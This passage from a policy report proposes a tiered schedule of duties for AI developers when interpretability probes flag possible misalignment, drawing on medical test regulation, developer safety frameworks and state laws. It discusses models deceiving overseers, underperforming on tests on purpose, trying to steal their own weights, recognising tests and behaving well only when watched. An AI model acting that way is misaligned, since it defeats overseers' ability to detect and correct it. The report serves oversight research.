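The collective action argument can justify demanding stronger evidence before halting, but it can't justify ruling out a halt whatever the evidence. In the earlier example, halting a sound model meant a loss of 20 and halting a misaligned one a benefit of 80, so the halt threshold was 20%. If half of that benefit disappears because customers would switch to a rival's equally dangerous model, the benefit falls to 40 and the threshold rises to 33%.

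The argument is also weaker for a fault in one model than for the problem Anthropic describes, in which every developer at a given level of capability would need safeguards that might take a long time to build. A developer that finds a hidden goal in one model can keep selling the previous model while it retrains the new one, and its rivals' models may not have the same fault. If the fault came from a training method that the whole industry used, a fix could take much longer and the argument would regain much of its force.

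A schedule of duties that ended in a halt would therefore need a new commitment from Anthropic. It could be much narrower than the old one, because it would cover a particular model with strong evidence against it rather than all development beyond a certain capability.

Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes pause voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the decision was proactive and did not follow an incident. It adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also describes a delay in training, but *Anthropic is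 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which is weak evidence that a short delay costs a developer less than it might fear, since investors might react quite differently to a halt caused by a fault in a model. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy so far relies mainly on the company's willingness to hold a model back.

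### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements for two levels of capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework classes deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", which lack these thresholds. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

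The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold aimed at misalignment. A model reaches it when it is so aware of its situation and so able to evade basic oversight that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is still a test of ability, because a loyal model could be just as capable of evading oversight. The framework suggests responding with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which is an output, not a reading of its internal computation. For models that can reason in ways such monitoring can't follow, the framework says further measures might be needed and are still being researched. Interpretability could be one of them, but the framework does not say what a developer must do after an interpretability signal.

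Both companies have revised their frameworks before, and newer versions may differ in these details.

### Procedures that resemble graded duties

Anthropic has used a milder trigger in the past. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy turned a threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would have to evaluate it further and speed up its preparations, but would not automatically have to strengthen its safeguards. Version 3.4 suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding mitigations, might be sensible for automated research too. Anthropic is therefore already familiar with the idea that weaker evidence should lead to a smaller duty, at least for capabilities.

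Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a graded duty for misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the review as a step Anthropic introduced before broader internal use of the model as an agent. An unofficial wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, gives more detail but is a weak source because it is a third-party summary. According to the page, Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of internal tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours while alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They tried to get the model to steal its own weights, checked whether it was underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, and replayed a week of real coding prompts.

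If that account is right, the review involved interpretability researchers before the decision was made, when a signal is most useful. It also restricted the model by default, without waiting for a signal. But a day is only long enough for tests prepared in advance. If a poorly validated probe flagged the model in the twentieth hour, the team could hardly measure the probe's false-positive rate in the remaining four. The review would need a rule for extending the hold, and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't contain one.

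By August the review had become a standing part of how Anthropic presents its case, with a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process" in the Risk Report's chapter on misalignment. This may matter because when a Risk Report describes a mitigation, the policy requires Anthropic either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. If the review counts as a mitigation, Anthropic can still skip it but would have to report doing so. The policy also requires Risk Reports to discuss whether certain decisions Anthropic made between reports to use a model internally still appear reasonable.

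The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adding a longer wait of 14 days before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones, and that the period could grow. Amodei proposes that lawmakers set a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help build the next. He mainly wants to slow self-improvement, but the wait would also give investigators time to follow up a signal. Fourteen days might be enough to build new behavioural tests around a suspicious reading, but the two-month study of the "concealment" probe in the earlier example would fit only within the longer period.

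### Who reviews the Risk Reports

Outside review could stop a developer from explaining away an awkward signal, but Anthropic's policy requires it only in some cases. Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to assess the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. In a full review, at least one outside organisation sees each section with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the reasoning, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but they can't block a deployment.

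Whether a model is "highly capable" is a matter of judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the February Risk Report, found that Anthropic's determination relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, because models had outgrown most of the relevant tests. In November, Anthropic reached a different conclusion about the company as a whole. In a stock-market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, says that Anthropic does not believe that model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Since the policy defines "highly capable" model by model, it isn't clear that the filing makes the next external review mandatory.

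Anthropic has sought reviews before the rule applied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Still, a veto is hard to reconcile with the policy's terms for a full review, which let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

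Reviewers who see only the finished report also depend on the developer to mention a signal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's review, addresses this by giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. A team with that access could, in principle, examine the log of interpretability readings and ask how the developer responded to each one.

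### What state law would add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a schedule of duties for interpretability signals, but a developer that included one in its framework could break the law by ignoring it.

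Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a schedule that appeared only in the policy might not be as enforceable as one in a framework. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover a company that advertised a schedule it didn't follow. A developer could weaken a schedule in its framework after an inconvenient reading, but it would have to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

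SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases where a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A probe reading alone would probably not qualify, but if an investigation of the reading uncovered such deception, the developer would have to report it.

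New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so this fine would be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. The fine alone would not deter a developer from releasing a valuable model, but publicity and the risk of further legal trouble might.

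Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. An auditor could fairly easily check whether a developer had logged a reading and run the second test its schedule required, but would find it much harder to check whether the developer had kept a promise to "strongly consider" pausing.

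## What the cases share, and a schedule of duties built from them

State laws could hold a developer to a published schedule of duties for interpretability signals, but the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't contain one. The medical rules and the AI cases provide most of what such a schedule needs, though some of it is a poor fit.

### Medical tests and AI methods compared

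| Case | Validation reached | Permitted use | Duty that a result triggers | Who assigns the status | How the status changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-use-only test | None required | Research | None | The maker, but the FDA can reject the label if the maker's conduct contradicts it | The maker starts a clinical study or seeks approval |
| Investigational test in an exempt study | Study in progress | Diagnosis, once an established method confirms the result | None, beyond confirming before anyone acts | The sponsor and an ethics board, but the FDA can overrule both | Approval, or a riskier use of the result |
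| Emergency-authorized test | "May be effective" | Patient care during the emergency | None for an ordinary result, but false results must go to the FDA | The FDA, after a government declaration | Approval, revocation or the end of the declaration |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Partial, with an unknown error rate for claims about intentions | Model audits | None fixed, but Anthropic chose to investigate | Anthropic | No published rule |
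| Steering against evaluation awareness | Some success on harmless model organisms, with unknown sensitivity | Anthropic cited it as reassurance | None fixed | Anthropic | No published rule |
| Deception probe | Good on some planted lies and poor on others | Research and trials of monitoring | None | Whoever runs the probe | No published rule |
| Misuse probe | A month of live traffic and about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks | Screening single exchanges | A second classifier reads the exchange, and the system may refuse | The developer | No published rule, but live traffic shows when performance changes |

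Someone other than the maker can reject the status the maker prefers for each of the medical tests, whereas the developer or research team that runs each AI method also decides how much its results count. The misuse probe has the best evidence of the AI methods in the table, and it is the only one whose flag automatically leads to a further step.

In medicine, a test's status depends on its use, so a test approved for breast cancer becomes investigational again when used for lung cancer. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to tests of language models. Evidence validates a particular interpretation and use of the results, and new base rates or new weights for errors create a new use that needs its own evidence. A probe could therefore be in a high tier for choosing which transcripts to read and in the bottom tier for deciding whether to release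 a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, similarly advises against decisions that extrapolate beyond the validated scope.

### The five tiers of TRUST

A schedule needs some way to decide which tier a method belongs in. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose one called TRUST. It has five tiers, which are meant to demand progressively stronger evidence:

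- **Task-Aligned PDR Foundations** (PDR stands for predictive, descriptive and relevant). The AI system makes accurate predictions, the interpretation faithfully describes how it reaches them, and particular people can use that description for a particular task.
- **Rigorous Epistemic Grounding.** Independent experts check the interpretations, ideally without knowing which are real and which are decoys, and the volume is small enough for them to do this properly.
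- **Unifying Semantic Understanding.** Similar inputs produce similar interpretations, and everyone involved understands the words in the same way.
- **Scope Transferability.** The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including artificial ones with known answers, and its developers have said where it doesn't apply.
- **Targeted Prospective Validation.** The method suggests an action, somebody takes it, and the outcome confirms the suggestion.

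The main example is the iterative random forest, an algorithm that looks for combinations of factors, such as genes, that act together. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations the algorithm suggested. That is impressive for biology, but with so few cases the true success rate could be from about 28% to 99%.

Sanchez and Yu grade four methods as "robust", "partial" or "unaddressed" on each of TRUST's five tiers. One of them, generative causal testing, predicts which ideas activate a region of the brain and then tests the prediction by having people listen to specially written stories. It is graded robust on the fifth tier but only partial on the other four. Because TRUST gives a method five grades and no overall rank, a developer would need further rules to work out which duties apply. Sanchez and Yu don't attach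 duties to the grades. Yu also co-wrote the papers behind all four methods. The grades don't look generous (two methods get "unaddressed" on the fifth tier), but self-grading would be hard to accept if a grade could stop a product launch.

### Whether TRUST suits misalignment detection

Scope Transferability carries over best. Model organisms are artificial cases with known answers, and a statement of where a method fails would be very useful to an auditor. The developer of the probe that caught a model's denials to enterprise customers but missed the same denials to free users would have to report that gap.

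The stability requirement is useful too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained relatives of NLAs to answer questions about an activation, and just rewording the question shifted their scores by about 10%. A method that unstable shouldn't be used for important decisions. But a stable method can still be consistently wrong, for example if it flags every transcript that mentions a spy.

Expert review is harder to transfer. A cardiologist can judge whether a gene plausibly affects the heart, but no one can look at a model's activations and say whether the model is scheming. The safeguards against bias still help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends not telling human checkers whether an explanation was randomly sampled, flagged by an automated check or already verified by other methods.

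The first tier needs rewriting because it requires predictive accuracy of the AI system under study, and a misaligned model may be extremely accurate. For misalignment, the developer needs to know how accurately the *method* separates misaligned models from sound ones.

The fifth tier has a more serious flaw for this purpose, because a method can qualify on its successes without a count of its failures. Anthropic used NLA descriptions to find the mistranslated training data behind Claude's replies in the wrong language, which seems to count as prospective validation. But nobody knows how often NLA claims about a model's intentions are wrong, and a clean NLA reading is still weak evidence that nothing is wrong. TRUST also has no tier for how well a method resists evasion.

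TRUST is therefore a good checklist for the quality of a method, but a duty to restrict or halt also needs measured error rates.

### How accurate a method must be

The likelihood ratio combines the two error rates into one number. It is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, so a ratio of 10 means that the method flags misaligned models ten times as often as sound ones. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

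odds of misalignment after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the running example, 1% of models are misaligned, so the odds of misalignment before a flag are 1 to 99. Restricting the model was worthwhile above a misalignment probability of about 6%, and halting it above 20%. The table gives the likelihood ratio that a flag needs to reach each threshold. The last column gives the number of independent sound models that the method must be tested on, without a false flag, to show at 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is low enough for that ratio. This assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

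| Response | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Sound models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 6% | 7 | 21 |
| Halt | 20% | 25 | 81 |
| Halt at once, although a decent second test is available | 47% | 88 | 292 |

Developers might find 21 fairly independent models that everyone accepts as sound if they pooled older models with long, clean records, but finding 81 looks very difficult. These figures depend on the assumed base rate. If only 0.1% of models are misaligned, each required ratio is about ten times higher.

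### A schedule with four tiers

The following schedule is this report's own proposal, based on the cases and the arithmetic. No regulator or developer has adopted it, and its deadlines are judgements that would need revising before real use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) rates interpretability work by how concrete its recommended actions are and how well they have been tested. The schedule recommends concrete actions, but no one has tested them.

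An outside assessor with no financial stake in the developer assigns the tier for each method and each use. An alarm is a signal that suggests misalignment. Each tier's duties include those of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Entry evidence | Duties after an alarm | Deadline | Promotion or demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A written description of the method and its settings | Record the alarm and investigate it by other means | Record within 2 days and investigate within 14 | Moves up when the assessor accepts a study plan; after 12 months of use in audits, the developer must submit one or stop using the method |
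| Under test | Fixed settings, a study plan, and success on planted flaws that the method wasn't trained on | Notify the assessor and seek confirmation from a different kind of evidence | Seek confirmation within 30 days and finish the study within 6 months | Moves up after a successful blind trial and down after a failed one |
| Provisional | A blind trial by outsiders that shows a likelihood ratio of at least 7 | Restrict the model while seeking confirmation | Restrict within 3 days and seek confirmation within 60 | Moves up after replication and a record of correct alarms; moves down if new evidence contradicts the trial |
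| Established | A likelihood ratio of at least 25, found by two separate groups, and past alarms that real models' behaviour later confirmed | Halt the deployment | Halt within 24 hours; the assessor decides within 14 days whether to continue | Moves down to provisional for each substantially new model until somebody repeats the key tests |

If the model isn't yet in use, the developer must delay its release until the investigation or confirmation attempt is finished or the deadline passes. If the developer misses a deadline, the duties of the next tier apply, but they can go no further than a restriction. A halt is required only if the alarm comes from an established method or the assessor orders one.

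In the earlier calculation, an immediate halt was the better choice only above 47% when a decent second test was available, yet the schedule allows a halt at 20% for an established method. The threshold can be lower because the initial halt lasts only 14 days, during which the developer runs the second test. The developer therefore loses much less than it would in the full halt that the calculation assumed.

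Under a separate rule, a developer may cite the absence of an alarm as evidence for release only if the method is at least provisional for that use and the developer publishes the method's sensitivity.

On this schedule, no current method for detecting hidden misalignment would be established, and probably none would be provisional.

### One alarm in each tier

Suppose the "concealment" probe flags a new model ten days before release. The following cases differ only in the evidence about the probe.

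If the probe is exploratory, its false-positive rate might be 1% or 20%, and a flag means about an 8% chance of misalignment. The developer logs the reading and builds behavioural tests around the situations where the probe was most active. Suppose those tests catch 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flag 1% of sound ones. If they find nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 3%, and the release goes ahead up to four days late. If they find deception, the chance rises to about 84%, and the developer should halt because of what the model did, even though the probe's tier is low.

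Suppose the probe is under test, meaning it has already found most of the flaws planted in a set of model organisms. The developer notifies the assessor and has 30 days to seek confirmation, so the release may slip by almost three weeks. If the model keeps recognising the behavioural tests as tests and the developer has no useful result by the deadline, the estimate is still about 8%. That is above the 6% threshold, so the developer releases the model but doesn't let it use tools unsupervised. The restriction lasts until somebody resolves the alarm or the study discredits the probe.

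A provisional probe would come with measured error rates. If a blind trial finds a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a flagged model has about a 15% chance of being misaligned. The developer restricts the model within three days and runs the second test from the first worked example. A positive result raises the chance to 59%, and the developer should halt. A negative result lowers it to 4%, and the restriction ends.

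With an established probe whose false-positive rate is 1%, the chance is about 48%, and the release stops within a day. A positive second test raises the chance to about 88%. A negative one lowers it only to about 17%, below the threshold for a halt but well above the threshold for a restriction, so the assessor should then lift the halt but not fully clear the model.

### Why a developer might prefer the bottom tier

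The main objection to the medical analogy is that the incentives are reversed. A company with a research-use-only test has a commercial reason to pay for the studies needed to move it up a tier, because approval lets the company sell the test to hospitals. In the schedule, moving up a tier adds duties rather than permitted uses. A developer that validates its probe becomes obliged to restrict or halt its own product, so it may do better by calling an inconvenient method exploratory for as long as possible.

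The running example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a developer runs the provisional probe on 1,000 models. It restricts 9 misaligned models, which averts 540 units of harm, and needlessly restricts about 50 sound ones, which loses about 200 units. Society gains about 340 units overall. But if the developer bears the whole loss and only a tenth of the harm, it loses about 200 units to avoid 54 and would be better off without the probe.

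Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure exists. Under Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, crossing certain capability thresholds could have required a pause. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A deception probe would probably create more room for such pressure than a capability test, since there is more to argue about.

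The most direct remedy is to have an outside assessor assign the tiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already contains suitable rules for choosing external reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside check that Anthropic followed its own procedures. The assessor could work under the same rules, but would need access to the log of readings. Williams and Freund worry that under the current policy Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework", and an assessor who saw only a finished report wouldn't change that much.

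Validation deadlines are meant to stop developers from putting off testing. Once a method has helped in audits for a year, it is no longer just a research idea, and the developer should either test it properly or stop using it. The obvious way to evade a deadline is to retire the probe and launch a nearly identical one under another name. The assessor would therefore have to judge by the developer's conduct, as the FDA does, and treat a probe with the same purpose and similar training data as the same method.

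Stricter duties for unresolved alarms discourage developers from leaving investigations unfinished. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes an automated decision system that assigns each case one of four levels of oversight: automatic processing, spot checks, a gate, or a hold. The system can raise a case above its default level but never lower it. Similarly, a developer should not be able to lower the tier of an open alarm. The assessor should be able to, because a study may show that the probe is useless, and there would then be no reason to keep a restriction based on it.

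Missed deadlines lead only to a restriction, because the passage of time isn't evidence. An 8% chance of misalignment doesn't become 20% just because a month has passed. The extra duty is justified as an incentive and by the harm the model could do in the meantime.

The rule about clean results should also help, since it restores part of the incentive to validate that exists in medicine. A developer must validate its probe before telling the public "our probe found nothing", just as a test maker must validate a test before selling it for diagnosis. The rule won't motivate a developer that is content to rely on other evidence.

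Even with all of these remedies, a developer could choose never to build the probe. To prevent this, the schedule would need to require every frontier model to undergo a minimum set of checks chosen by someone other than the developer.

### The developer's counter-case

A developer could reasonably object that the schedule would put it at a disadvantage for running interpretability probes. With 20 exploratory probes like those in the earlier example, almost two in three sound models would set off at least one false alarm. Each of those releases could then face an investigation of up to two weeks. A competitor with no interpretability team would launch on time, so the developer's sensible commercial response would be to close its own.

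This argument is strong against heavy duties in the bottom tier but weaker against light ones. Many false alarms take only minutes to explain. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 internal coding transcripts for evaluation awareness, their NLA measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The developer has up to fourteen days and can investigate several alarms at once. It can also treat the 20 probes as a single procedure and choose stricter cutoffs, if it sets the rule beforehand.

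Karnofsky argues more broadly for getting as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". Rules that demand a lot for a modest benefit can divert safety staff from more important work and provoke a backlash. People who find a rule unreasonable may also follow its letter and ignore its purpose. For interpretability, the result could be what *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) calls "explanation theater", plausible accounts of a model's internals that satisfy an audit without establishing anything.

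Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that its model posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a substantial controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A misalignment alarm could easily remain unresolved for as long. Karnofsky thinks a company that slowed down alone then would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

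This is a good reason not to let an unresolved alarm automatically trigger a halt. It also suggests that the assessor should distinguish a developer that investigated and found nothing conclusive from one that didn't investigate. The first should be able to propose a less disruptive restriction, such as closer monitoring.

But the same example gives some support to the schedule. Anthropic adopted the safeguards without proof that the risk was high, and it kept selling the model. Karnofsky credits the company's policy with making its models more resistant to misuse, and concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A blind trial with 21 sound models may be such a target, but one with 81 probably isn't achievable yet, so a deadline for the top tier would be a mistake.

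His most difficult point for any schedule is that people find it easier to be honest about risk when honesty has no drastic consequences. A developer that knows a certain conclusion will stop its launch will be tempted to avoid that conclusion. The best available answer is to separate the people who judge the method from those who would lose money if the launch stopped, but this is only a partial answer because the developer's own staff still collect the readings.

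### Whether anyone would obey a halt

The top tier assumes that a developer will stop a valuable product because of a pattern inside a model. Ryan Greenblatt doubts this in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025). He imagines a method that honestly predicts the effects of a model's actions. It shows that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would do any harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doesn't think this would persuade the relevant people to do anything drastic, even if theory and experiment supported the method extremely well. He argues that evidence can justify costly action only if it rests at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

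He still thinks internal evidence can help researchers find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves. It can also lead people who believe it to act differently, as long as the changes aren't too expensive. And it might trigger "well-enforced preexisting commitments", perhaps a legally binding contract. He describes such a contract as effectively a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment.

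Greenblatt supports his main claim mostly with the thought experiment, and some commenters disagree in the replies to *To be legible* on the forum LessWrong. One points out that doctors sometimes intervene because of electrical activity in the brain, without any outward symptom, since experience has linked certain patterns to later illness. Another expects that if a deception probe worked, researchers could investigate an alarm and either find convincing evidence of scheming or learn that the alarm was false. Greenblatt accepts that a method would become more convincing if it detected misalignment that people had already found through behaviour, but he suspects the difference would be small unless this happened many times, with models in real use.

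The medical comparison seems right about what could eventually persuade people, and Greenblatt seems right about how much evidence they would need. Doctors trust brain recordings because they have seen many patients, so the schedule requires an established method to have a record of alarms that real models' behaviour later confirmed. Most of the behavioural support then comes before a new alarm, when there is time to examine it and no launch depends on it.

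His argument also implies that a duty to halt has to exist before the alarm. A developer will find it much easier to accept at that point than after it. In the example with the established probe, about 1% of models are sound but flagged, and halting a sound model loses 20 units, so the expected loss from promising to halt is about 0.2 units per model. Once the probe has flagged a model, the expected loss from halting it is about 10 units, roughly fifty times as much, so the developer will be tempted to break the promise.

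Whether the commitment is "well-enforced" then matters more than its wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Karnofsky replies to this kind of criticism that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. Both views are reasons not to leave the duty to halt in a policy the developer can change. A contract with an outside body, or a compliance framework a state can enforce, would be better. Even then, the terms should prevent a developer from weakening the duty while an alarm is open.

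A team should spend the first days of a halt mainly looking for behaviour that other people can assess. Greenblatt warns that with enough effort researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned. The team should therefore apply the same search, with the same effort, to an earlier model that nobody suspects. If both models misbehave equally often, the search provides very little evidence against the suspected one.

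If the search finds clear misconduct, the developer can continue the halt on evidence that could persuade its board, its customers and a regulator. If it finds nothing, the chance of misalignment in the example is still about 17%, and the schedule replaces the halt with a restriction. A model careful enough never to misbehave when observed would then return to use after two weeks under tighter limits, even though internal evidence would be most valuable for that kind of model. An assessor who thought the possible harm was more than about five times the loss from halting a sound model would have a threshold below 17% and should keep the halt in place.
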